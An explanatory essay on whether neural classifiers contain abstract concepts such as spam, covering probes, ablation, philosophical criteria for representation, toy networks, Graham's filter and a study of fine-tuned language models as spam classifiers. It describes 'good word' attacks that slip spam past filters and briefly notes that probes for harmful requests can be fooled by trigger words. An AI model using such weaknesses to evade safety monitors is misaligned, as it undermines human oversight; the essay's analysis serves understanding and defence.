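# Does a neural classifier contain the concept it seems to use? Locating abstract properties such as spamminess inside trained networks

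## What it means for a classifier to contain a concept

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Most modern classifiers are artificial neural networks, which engineers train on examples labeled with the right answer instead of writing rules for them. The trained network often sorts new inputs very well, even though nobody has written down what defines the category. This has led researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy to ask what such a network has learned. It may contain a signal for the property of being spam, or it may respond only to observable cues that tend to go with spam, such as the word "free". The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what it means to say that "the network has the concept of spam", since the phrase can mean several different things.

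### Units, layers and scores

A neural network works on numbers, so the email first has to become a list of them. The list might hold the number of times "free" occurs, the number of links, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the sender is in the recipient's address book. These numbers go to a layer of units, also known as neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero:

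a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation on that input. If a unit has weights 2, 1 and −3 and a constant of 0, an email from a stranger with two uses of "free" and one link gives it an activation of 2·2 + 1·1 − 3·0 = 5. The same email from a known sender gives 2. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, through all the network's hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output). A last unit combines the activations of the final hidden layer into an output score, and the filter blocks any email that scores above a threshold. Every spam filter has this one number that goes with the label "spam", so the interesting question is about the layers before it.

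The weights start out random. During training, the network scores labelled emails, a formula measures how far the scores are from the labels, and an algorithm, usually a version of gradient descent, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nothing in this process rewards the network for responding to spam as such. Freiesleben (2023) points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that when every mistake counts the same, the best possible predictor outputs the most probable label for each input, and that networks exploit accidental correlations just as much as causes.

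### Directions, probes and interventions

The activations of a whole layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A researcher can look at one entry, which is a single unit's activation, or at a direction, which is a weighted combination of the layer's units treated as a single signal. If two units have activations of 5 and 2, the direction that adds the first and subtracts the second has the value 3. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defines a representation as linear when its features (internal signals that vary with something about the input) correspond to directions. There is good reason to expect this in neural networks, because each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum and can therefore pick out a direction in one step.

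A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of a network whose own weights stay fixed. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech. It receives a language model's activations for each word of "The cat meows for dinner" and must output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. For the spam filter, a researcher would record a hidden layer's activations on a few thousand emails, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest.

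Probes only read a network's activations, while an intervention changes them and lets the rest of the network run on the altered values. For example, one could copy a unit's activation on a scam email into the network while it processes a harmless one and see whether the spam score goes up. Another intervention, ablation, switches off a unit or direction, for instance by setting a unit to zero on every email. If the filter then lets lottery scams through and otherwise behaves as before, the unit did something specific to lottery scams.

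### Four different claims

Someone who says that a filter has the concept of spam may mean that it sorts emails correctly, that its activations carry information about which emails are spam, that it uses this information, or that it holds the information explicitly. People often confuse these claims.

Whether a classifier sorts correctly depends only on its inputs and outputs. Freiesleben cites a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If the test photographs have snow in the same places as the training photographs, we can't tell this from its answers.

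Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, measures the information that activations h carry about a property Z as the mutual information I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h). Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before one looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all emails are spam, H(Z) is one bit, and activations that determine whether an email is spam carry the whole bit. A probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information because its expected cross-entropy loss (the usual measure of error) cannot fall below H(Z | h), so a successful probe proves that the activations carry information about Z.

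Carrying information about spam is a weak test of whether a hidden layer contains the concept. The network computes each hidden layer from the input alone, so the input already carries at least as much information about spam as any hidden layer does. Things can also carry information that plays no part in what they do. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, but this information doesn't help anyone find Union Station.

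A network may carry information that it does not use, so its use of the information has to be tested separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) collects cases where the information is unused or its use is unclear. In human vision, experimenters can decode an object's category from activity in broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise. Language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require, and a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much a property matters to the model's behaviour. Researchers usually test for use by removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

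### What "explicitly" means

Explicitness is the hardest of the four claims to define. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposed judging it by how much computation a system needs to extract the information. Kirsh thought that intuitions such as "information is explicit when it is written out somewhere, as a word is on a page" are confused. In one of Kirsh's examples, the numeral "5" and the expression "fifth root of 3125" pick out the same number, but the expression encodes it less explicitly because the reader has to work out the root. The measure depends on the reader, since someone who has memorised the powers of five gets from 3125 to 5 immediately.

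The original proposal counted information as explicit only if it could be extracted in constant time, which drew the objection that hardly any sentence of ordinary language would qualify. Treating explicitness as a matter of degree seems better. *Explicitness with psychological ground* does this but keeps a structural requirement, which places it between what Kirsh called the structural view and the process view. On the structural view, one would want to find an identifiable part of a spam filter that stands for spam, whereas on the process view a pattern spread over two hundred units is just as good, provided that the next layer can extract the answer with little computation.

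Neuroscientists later gave the processing idea a concrete test. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) counts information as explicit when a linear decoder can read it, because downstream neurons could then plausibly read it "in a single step". *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) gives the same reason, that a neuron receiving enough of the activity pattern could do what the linear decoder does. A linear probe on a neural network is also a linear decoder, so "explicit" has come to mean "readable by a linear probe".

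Linear decodability is a reasonable translation of Kirsh's idea, but it changes the idea in two ways. It replaces a scale with a cut-off at one step, and it replaces the system's actual resources with a hypothetical decoder. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the assumption behind the second change explicit by noting that linear decodability amounts to a usable format if one assumes that the brain can do linear but not nonlinear decoding. *Decoding the Brain* describes the further inference that if a linear classifier can exploit the information, the brain must use it, or be able to. This inference leaves a large gap, because a unit with the right weights could read spamminess off a layer even if the network has no such unit.

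A linear probe may miss information that the network uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a network with several layers remaining can decode them. More powerful probes would find such information, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a probe with enough capacity may learn the task itself instead of revealing what was already in the activations. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and measure how much worse it performs.

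The test can also be too easy to pass. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran a simulation in which the input depended on two hidden numbers. They compared trained networks with networks of the same design whose weights were still random. Once the layer had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly from either kind. The networks differed in how much of the variation in their activations the two numbers accounted for. In random networks the share levelled off at around 0.2. In trained networks of 1,024 units it was 0.99 with a strong penalty on large weights and 0.78 without the penalty, although the probe's score was perfect in both. So a linear probe can succeed on a layer that has learned nothing, and its success doesn't show whether the property accounts for most of the variation in the layer's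 activations or very little.

A classifier computes its output score from a weighted sum of its last hidden layer, so if it sorts well, the categories must be linearly separable in that layer, as Davies and Khakzar note in discussing why people favour linear probes. If a layer explicitly holds any concept that is linearly separable in it, then every good spam filter explicitly holds the spam label in its last hidden layer, and we learn nothing new by finding it there with a probe.

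### Freiesleben's two criteria and Harding's three

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly which combination of these claims amounts to representing a concept. Freiesleben starts from what concepts are for. They apply to some things and not to others: the Munich metro and the London metro both fall under "metro". They also enable someone to perform tasks. A child has learned addition if she gets moderately difficult sums right that she has never seen before, and she may have learned it only in part, if negative numbers still defeat her. This gives two conditions for a part U of a model to represent a learned concept C:

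- Coactivation: U activates when the model receives instances of C.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating U takes away or changes the role of C in the prediction.

Under this definition, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if removing it leaves the network unable to do common sums. The part can be a variable, a parameter or some composition of these, which includes directions and large groups of units. Freiesleben's negative conclusion applies only to single units.

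Taken literally, coactivation is an odd condition. A unit that is active on every email is active on all the spam, and it may even pass an ablation test, since later layers can depend on its constant contribution. A unit that falls silent exactly when spam arrives fails the condition, although it tells the two kinds of email apart perfectly. Harding's first criterion avoids both problems because it is about information. Harding considers a system S that performs a task D, and the pattern of activations h(D) that some component produces over all the inputs in the task. The pattern represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

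- Information: the pattern bears information about Z.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations on some input to misrepresent Z.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, since philosophers disagree about the details, and spends most of the paper on how to test them. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a property Z. Showing that the network uses this information is harder, because nobody knows how the later layers decode what they receive. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and considers every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in, provisionally requiring them to be linear and small. An ablation has to make all of these probes less certain about Z while leaving the results of probes for other properties roughly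 unchanged. The system's output must then get worse in a way that makes sense given what was removed. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If ablating grammatical number moves this to 50% each, the model was using information about number. If it moves to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the ablation has affected something else. No one can check every probe or every other property, so an experiment can only approximate this standard, and Harding accepts that the evidence will come in degrees.

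Harding includes the third criterion so that representations can explain failures as well as successes. In a toy example, BERT, a language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation requires that the activations can be wrong about a word's part of speech, not just lack information about it. The test is to correct the activations, so that the stand-in probes move towards "noun" and other probes don't change, and see whether the model then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt the three criteria, writing that "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." They test the last criterion by causing an error instead: they would patch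 information about a property into the activations for an input that lacks it, and check that the model becomes more likely to treat the input as having it.

Yetman disagrees, arguing that misrepresentation has no place among the criteria for diagnosing representations because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Someone who holds the map of Toronto the right way round will reliably find the Eaton Centre, while someone who lines up its compass rose backwards will reliably get lost, even though the map is accurate. A driver who keeps to the highways does as well with a map that has only the highways right as with a perfect one. So a system can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with an inaccurate one, depending on how it uses what it has. Yetman instead proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: the internal state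 carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds Harding's third criterion redundant for its purposes.

The maps do show that accuracy and success do not always go together. But Harding grants that a misrepresentation does not always make performance worse, and the criterion only requires that error be possible. That possibility seems worth keeping for a spam filter. Suppose a friend writes to offer a free concert ticket and a hidden unit becomes active. The unit is correct if it signals the word "free" but mistaken if it signals spam. If "free" occurred in all of the spam training emails and in no others, then on those emails the unit carries the same information about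 the word as about spam, and ablating it does the same damage whichever it signals. We therefore cannot tell from information and use which one it represents. Yetman's demand for robust behaviour offers another way to distinguish them, since a filter that depends on "free" will fail once spammers stop writing it. Either approach requires testing the network on spam that lacks the word or legitimate emails that contain it.

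### Abstraction with and without a symbol

These criteria don't determine what form the representation of an abstract property should take. One model is a symbol, such as the true-or-false variable is_spam that a programmer might include in a handwritten spam filter for other parts of the program to look up. The neural network equivalent would be a dedicated unit that responds to spam and that the network uses to identify it. A different notion of abstraction is invariance, which means that the response stays the same when surface details change.

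Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, develops a version of the second notion from an old puzzle. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley ridiculed the thought that anyone could have such an idea. Buckner answers that the general idea need not be a picture of a triangle. Images can be represented as points in a space where similar images lie close together. At first the points for triangles and squares are mixed together, because images also vary in size, position and rotation, which computer vision researchers call nuisance variables. A small tilted triangle may look more like a small tilted square than like a large upright triangle. A network can transform the space step by step until the triangles lie near one another, in a region that a flat boundary separates from the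 squares. That region is the abstract category, and Buckner calls the process that produces it transformational abstraction.

Image networks rely mainly on two kinds of operation. Some units respond to a feature, such as an edge, at one particular place. Others pool the activity of several neighbouring units of the first kind, so their activation hardly changes when the edge moves a little. Repeating these operations makes the network tolerant of larger and larger changes. Buckner uses the word "tolerance" because everyday categories such as chairs have no perfectly invariant essence, and does not claim that the result is a concept in the full sense, with standards of correctness that people share.

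A network can have this kind of abstraction without having a symbol. Here is a made-up hidden layer with two units, A and B, and their activations on six shapes:

| Shape | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small triangle | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Tilted triangle | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Large triangle | 1 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Small square | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Tilted square | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Large square | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

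No threshold on either unit alone separates the triangles from the squares, because A is more active on the small square than on two of the triangles, and B is more active on the large square than on the small triangle. The sum of their activations does separate the shapes, and it does not vary with size or tilt. An output unit that adds the two activations and subtracts 4 is positive for every triangle and negative for every square.

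The sum of A and B could count as the symbol, but it has no part of the layer to itself, unlike a variable in a program. The difference between the same two units encodes the shape's size and tilt, so switching off either unit disturbs both readings. If B is set to zero, the output unit no longer gives any triangle a positive score, and A alone does not distinguish a large triangle from a tilted square.

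## Spam filters: the same decisions with and without a spam unit

Whether a filter has a signal for spam depends on what spam is, and the usual definition has little to do with a message's wording. Spamhaus, which publishes a widely used blocklist of spam senders, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email and says it is "about consent, not content". "Unsolicited" means that the recipient has not given verifiable permission, and "bulk" means that the message is part of a larger set with substantively the same content. A message must be both to count as spam, which excludes job enquiries, because they aren't bulk, and subscriber newsletters, because the recipients agreed to receive them.

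This makes spam hard to identify from text alone. Suppose a shop sends the same newsletter to Ana, who signed up for it, and to Ben, whose address the shop bought from a broker. The two copies contain the same words, but only Ben's is spam. A filter that reads only the words has to classify both copies the same way, so it is wrong about one of them no matter how it works inside. A single message also doesn't show how many others were sent with it.

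Other definitions have the same difficulty. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002), an essay that made statistical filtering popular among programmers, proposes "unsolicited automated email". If a neighbour hears that you want an old Raleigh bicycle and emails to offer you one, the email is unsolicited and commercial, but you would be glad to get it. Mass email for a political cause is spam even though nobody is selling anything. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) cites a definition from TREC, a series of public tests of text-search systems, which adds that the sender has no current relationship with the recipient. According to CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, many large providers count as spam whatever their users complain about. That is a different property, because people complain about newsletters they signed up for and forgot.

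People who have only the text run into the same problem. Cormack reports significant disagreement about perhaps 3% of messages. *Spam*, Brunton's 2013 history of junk email, describes how Cormack and a colleague, Thomas Lynam, tried to label the internal email that a US regulator had released from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They found many messages very difficult to judge because they could not tell how the sender and receiver knew each other. They had marked stock tips, betting-pool announcements and religious bulk mail as spam, but later suspected that much of it was not, because colleagues at Enron sent such things to one another.

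Filters work well anyway, because most unsolicited bulk mail is written to sell something. So a filter could classify nearly all mail correctly by responding to sales language, without any signal for whether the recipient agreed to receive a message or how many copies were sent.

### How a filter adds up cues

Graham's filter starts from two piles of about 4,000 emails each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail, and counts how often every word occurs in each pile. If a word occurs b times in B spam emails and g times in G legitimate ones, its spam probability is

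p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Graham doubled the legitimate count by trial and error, to make the filter less likely to block good mail. A word that occurs 30 times in 4,000 spam emails and 5 times in 4,000 legitimate ones gets 0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.0025) = 0.75. The filter keeps all values between 0.01 and 0.99 and gives words it has never seen 0.4. For a new email, it takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

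P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

The filter treats the email as spam if P is more than 0.9.

This looks like multiplication, but it becomes a sum if we take the logarithm of the odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + ln(p₁₅ / (1 − p₁₅))

Each word is now worth a fixed number of points. A word with probability 0.99 adds 4.6, one with probability 0.5 adds nothing, and one with probability 0.01 subtracts 4.6. The threshold of 0.9 becomes 2.2 points.

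One of Graham's examples shows how much can depend on a single cue. The fifteen words the filter used from this spam email included "madam", "promotion" and "republic", at 0.99 each, and innocent-looking words such as "shortest" and "sorry". The points add up to 2.23, which gives a probability of 0.9027, just enough to block the email. "Republic" had a high probability mostly because of the Nigerian scam emails in the spam pile, and this email was a different kind of spam. Without the word's 4.6 points, the total would be −2.4 and the probability about 9% (in practice another word would take its place among the fifteen). Graham didn't think this was entirely a coincidence, since dubious business propositions often involve countries with "Republic" in their names. That seems right, and it makes the word a good example of a cue, because it is associated with spam for a reason but isn't what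 makes the email spam. The filter has no term for whether the email was automated, although Graham's definition of spam depends on that.

Newer filters of this type learn the points directly. Stalwart, a current mail server, uses logistic regression. It multiplies each feature of a message by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The features include words, header properties, and the domains of the sender and the links. According to Stalwart's documentation, each feature's weight is its contribution to the decision. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) points out that naive Bayes filters (the family to which Graham's method is related) and logistic regression both reduce to a list of weights and a threshold. They differ in how training sets the weights.

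Stalwart partly handles the case of Ana and Ben. Each account has its own weights, trained only on its owner's mail, in addition to the weights all users share, so one person can keep a newsletter that others mark as spam. If Ben reports the shop's emails, later ones will get a higher spam score for him than for Ana. But the filter learns only that Ben complained, and he could also have complained about a newsletter he had signed up for.

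### Three networks that agree on every message

A weighted sum has no hidden layer, but some spam filters include a neural network, which can have one. The mail filter Rspamd has an experimental *Neural network module*, off by default, that classifies messages using the results of the filter's other rules. In *Learning Spam* (2003), Massey, Thomure and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on yes/no features, such as whether a particular word occurs. These networks were too large to follow by hand, but a made-up filter with three cues is enough to show what we can and can't learn from a hidden layer.

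Let x₁ be 1 if the message contains the word "free" and 0 if it does not. Let x₂ be 1 if it contains a link, and x₃ be 1 if the sender is unknown. For the sake of the example, a message counts as spam if it has at least two of the three cues. Here are three networks that all apply this rule:

- Network A has one hidden unit, a = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The message is spam if a is at least 1.5.
- Network B has a hidden unit for each pair of cues: b₁₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and b₁₃ and b₂₃ in the same way. The message is spam if the three activations add up to at least 0.5.
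- Network C has two hidden units, c₁ = 2x₁ + x₃ and c₂ = 2x₂ + x₃. The message is spam if they add up to at least 3.

Take a message from a stranger that contains "free" but no link, so x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. In Network A, the hidden unit has an activation of 2, which is above 1.5. In Network B, b₁₃ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the other two units are at 0, so the sum is 1, which is above 0.5. In Network C, the units have activations of 3 and 1, and their sum is 4. All three networks call it spam. There are only eight possible messages, so we can check the rest in the same way:

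| x₁ x₂ x₃ | A: a | B: b₁₂, b₁₃, b₂₃ | C: c₁, c₂ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | legitimate |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0 | legitimate |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2 | legitimate |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | legitimate |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2 | spam |
| 1 0 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 3, 1 | spam |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 3 | spam |
| 1 1 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3 | spam |

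Network A has what most people would call a spam unit. The unit's activation rises with every cue, and a threshold on it classifies the message. Each unit in Network B is active only on spam, but is inactive on two of the four spam patterns. In Network C, no single unit is enough to identify spam. For example, c₁ is 2 on a legitimate message whose only cue is "free", but only 1 on a spam message that comes from a stranger and contains a link.

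Ablation also gives three different results, even though the networks make the same decisions on every email. If we set the unit in Network A to zero, every message gets the score of an empty one, and the network misses all four spam patterns. Switching off b₁₂ in Network B makes it miss only the message with "free" and a link from a known sender, because the message with all three cues still activates the other two units. If we switch off c₁ in Network C, c₂ has to reach 3 alone. It does so on two of the spam patterns, and the network misses the other two.

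Even these counts depend on the choice of threshold. In Network C, the sum of the two units is always 0, 2, 4 or 6, so a threshold of 3.5 would give the same eight verdicts as a threshold of 3. But with 3.5, neither unit could reach the threshold alone, and ablating either one would make the network miss all four spam patterns. Training on verdicts gives no reason to prefer one threshold to the other. An ablation result therefore depends partly on the margin around the network's threshold, and someone who found that one unit of Network C was "necessary for detecting spam" might have learned only about that margin.

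The hidden layers also differ in what information they keep. Cormack distinguishes hard classifiers, which return a verdict, from soft ones, which return a degree, and notes that many filters are soft inside and apply a threshold at the end. *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) explains that each filter had to return both a judgement and a "spamminess score". Networks A and C could provide a sensible score, since a counts the cues and c₁ + c₂ is twice the count. In Network B, a message with no cues and a message with one cue produce identical activations, 0, 0, 0, so the later part of the network can't tell them apart. The degree of spamminess is lost for every message below the threshold, though some of it survives above, where two cues give a sum of 1 and three give 3. A user who wants a stricter filter that blocks anything with even one cue can lower the threshold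 to 0.5 in Network A, but no threshold in Network B will do this. Network B does, however, keep track of which pair of cues a message had, which Network A does not.

A fourth network can make the same decisions with no hidden units. In networks A and C the sums are never negative, so replacing negative values with zero changes nothing. Massey and colleagues note that without some nonlinear step, a network with several layers is equivalent to a perceptron, which is a single weighted sum with a threshold. Networks A and C therefore both reduce to checking whether the cues x₁, x₂ and x₃ add up to at least 1.5.

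### An earlier version of the contrast

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Neural Categories*, drew a similar comparison using invented objects. "Bleggs" are typically blue, egg-shaped and furred, glow in the dark and contain vanadium, while "rubes" are red, cube-shaped and smooth, don't glow and contain palladium. Network 1 has a unit for each of the five characteristics and a connection between every two of them, but no unit for being a blegg. When someone enters "furred" and "egg-shaped", activation passes back and forth between the units until the network settles on predictions for the other three characteristics. In Network 2, the five units connect only to a sixth, central unit, which collects activation from the observed characteristics and passes it on to the others.

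Yudkowsky thought the central unit was usually the better design. Network 2, which has one, answers in one step instead of settling over time, and it needs one connection per characteristic instead of one per pair. That means 5 connections instead of 10 for bleggs, and 100 instead of 4,950 for a hundred characteristics. But Network 1, which connects the characteristics in pairs, can easily represent some facts that Network 2 can't, such as that red objects never glow, even if they are furred and otherwise resemble bleggs. A reader later commented that the essay's assumptions about neural networks are dated, which is fair, but the comparison doesn't depend on them.

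Yudkowsky's networks differ in the predictions they can make, so one could tell them apart without looking inside them. Networks A, B and C, however, make all the same decisions, so any message that fools one fools the others.

The follow-up essay, *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, adds that every unit in Network 1 corresponds to something one could check about the object. Network 2 also has a central unit, which is still there after someone has checked all five characteristics. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why people feel that there is a further question about whether the thing is really a blegg. There is no further question about bleggs, but there is about spam, because somebody can know every word of the shop's newsletter and still not know whether Ben agreed to receive it. The central unit of a spam filter can't determine this either, since it receives only the cues.

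### The direction that has to be there

If no single unit stands for spam, we can look for a direction instead. The last hidden layer always has one, because the weights that turn this layer into the output score define a direction, and the threshold on the score separates the messages the network classifies as spam from the rest along it. In Network B this direction is the sum of the three units, and in Network C it is the sum of the two.

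This argument applies even if the network is bad at detecting spam. It holds for a filter with random weights and for one that blocks all mail with an even number of words. A researcher can therefore train a probe to predict the network's own verdicts perfectly from the last hidden layer, whatever the network has learned.

Earlier layers aren't guaranteed to have a separating direction, but finding one there still wouldn't show that the layer contains the abstract concept of spam. In the three-cue example, the input already has such a direction, because the sum of x₁, x₂ and x₃ separates spam from legitimate mail perfectly. If a separating direction were enough for abstraction, the raw list of cues would have to contain the abstract concept of spam, and a list of three yes/no answers surely doesn't.

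So a researcher has to compare the hidden layer with the input. Sometimes the network computes a direction in the hidden layer that the input lacks. Suppose that either of two cues is suspicious on its own but the two together are harmless (Yudkowsky has a similar example with colour and shape). No weighted sum of the two cues can sort these messages, because each cue has to raise the score when it is alone and the two together must not. A hidden layer with the units g = x₁ + x₂ and h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) provides the missing direction, g − 2h, which is 1 when exactly one cue is present and 0 otherwise.

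That would still be a direction for a combination of cues. Testing whether it tracks spam itself requires spam that lacks the usual cues, or legitimate messages that have them. Spammers have long sent the first kind to get past real filters.

### What happens when the cues change

In a "good word" attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail to a message. Lowd and Meek tested such attacks on a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter, both trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. With the right additions, half of the previously blocked spam got through. Both filters only add up weights, so enough negative terms can cancel any positive total. Graham had already seen this happen by accident, when a spam got past his filter because it mentioned Perl, Python and other things that a programmer's friends write about. Five of its innocent words took 23 points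 off its spam score, while the three words that pointed to spam added only 10.

The added words lower the message's score, but they do not change whether the recipient agreed to receive the message or how many people got it, so it is as much spam as before. This is strong evidence that the scores followed the cues, and it can be gathered without looking inside the filter. The added words also lower the score in filters with hidden layers if they compute the same function, as networks A, B and C do, so a dedicated spam unit would not prevent this. Probes for harmful requests can have a similar weakness when they react to trigger words.

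Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was an effective defence. After they retrained both filters on messages containing the added words, the filters recovered roughly their original accuracy against the attacks. The same process had apparently been happening outside the experiment. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, which Lowd and Meek attributed to spammers' habit of padding messages with such words. A word can therefore switch between indicating legitimate mail and indicating spam within a few years, even though the definition of spam stays the same. Retraining keeps a filter useful by giving it new cues, but it does not make the filter respond to consent.

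These were simple filters, and one might hope that a large language model, which has read a great deal about spam, would do better. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, took three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a version of Mistral) and trained them further to answer "SPAM" or "LEGIT". They used three sets of email:

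- about 33,700 emails from the Enron corpus, from the early 2000s and mostly formal in style;
- about 6,600 from SpamAssassin, a more varied collection that includes technical mailing lists, personal messages and newsletters;
- about 18,600 from a collection of phishing emails (messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money) from around 2020.

The table shows their F1 scores on emails held out from training. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, with recall, the share of spam that gets flagged. The study averages F1 over the two classes, and a perfect score is 1.

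| Further training | Test emails | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all three sets | 0.588 | 0.502 | 0.705 |
| Enron only | Enron | 0.783 | 0.597 | 0.809 |
| All three sets | all three sets | 0.665 | 0.913 | 0.838 |
| All three sets, with written reasoning | all three sets | 0.727 | 0.705 | 0.757 |

Bobe and colleagues conclude that Gemma benefits from varied training data and that Llama fails to integrate it. The second claim is based on Llama's drop from 0.783 to 0.665, but those two scores come from different test emails, and the mixed set may just be harder. The table doesn't include the most direct test of generalisation, training a model on Enron and testing it on the other two collections. Training the models to list warning signs before answering helped Llama somewhat and made Gemma much worse.

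Bobe and colleagues used SHAP to find out which words Gemma was responding to. SHAP gives each word a share of the credit for a decision, equal to the average change in the spam probability when the word is added, taken over all combinations of the other words. A real email has too many combinations to run, so the software approximates the average by treating words in groups. In a security newsletter that the dataset labelled as spam and Gemma classified as legitimate, "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the decision towards legitimate and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". Bobe and colleagues infer that the model had learned to treat a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimacy. They examined representative failures by hand, so we don't know how many of Gemma's errors this explains. It is also strange to call this example a failure of understanding, because whether a newsletter is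 spam depends on whether the reader subscribed, which Gemma could not know.

The labels also have problems. Bobe and colleagues found a "Nigerian prince" letter and a get-rich-quick offer labeled legitimate, both of which Gemma classified as spam because of words such as "transaction" and "MONEY". They then ran Gemma on all three collections and counted an email as a potential mislabel if Gemma gave it a different label with more than 91% confidence. This flagged 9,834 of the 54,743 emails (18%), including 22% of the phishing collection, 17% of Enron and 1% of SpamAssassin.

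This figure is not an error rate for the labels, and the study recommends manual checks. A model that wrongly treats some cue as decisive will confidently disagree with correct labels. The study's results are also hard to reconcile. If Gemma disagrees with 18% of the labels, it can match at most 82% of them, yet its accuracy on held-out mail was 91%. The study also describes the phishing collection as entirely phishing, but reports that the flagged emails were labeled "legitimate". Some labels are certainly wrong, but others may be right for reasons that the text doesn't show, as with the Enron messages that Cormack and Lynam could not judge. For example, an email that quotes a scam letter to warn others on a mailing list is legitimate.

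The last part of the study examines the attention heads of a fine-tuned model. For each word, an attention head draws information from other words in the text, and a map of its weights shows which words it connects. Bobe and colleagues compared these maps for a harmless email and a version of it with one suspicious element added. One head connected "Action Required" in the subject line to "Dear Valued Customer", another connected "permanent" to "suspension", and a third connected "here" to a web address written as a string of numbers. The researchers call these heads detectors for generic greetings, threats and suspicious links.

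If the names are right, the heads detect cues, and none of them is a candidate for spam as such, unlike the features that researchers have labelled "spam" in other language models. Graham mentioned the numerical web address in 2002 as an extremely incriminating sign, so a model with billions of parameters may be relying on some of the same evidence as a word counter. Even the claim that the heads detect cues needs better support. The study describes its maps as evidence of a direct causal link, but a map shows only where a head draws information from. Testing whether the model uses the "threat detector" would require switching it off and checking whether threatening emails get through. Comparing two emails in one model also can't show that the extra training created these heads, since they might have been there before.

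### Do filters have a stand-in for the concept?

The question of whether the filter has the concept of spam may have an answer between yes and no. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, suggests one. Something in a network is a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks T, if it plays the same causal roles as a concept would in every task in T but not in some task outside T. It is like a colleague who votes for you in a meeting but does not take over the rest of your job. Boge thinks we should be cautious about crediting networks with full concepts because concepts connect to one another in open-ended ways. A biology student may start with a vague idea of epigenetics and keep adding to it for years, while a network is trained for one fixed objective.

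A spam filter can replace a human assistant for ordinary mail but fail as soon as someone adds the right words to a message. Both "it knows what spam is" and "it only counts words" can therefore sound reasonable, since the speakers may have different tasks in mind.

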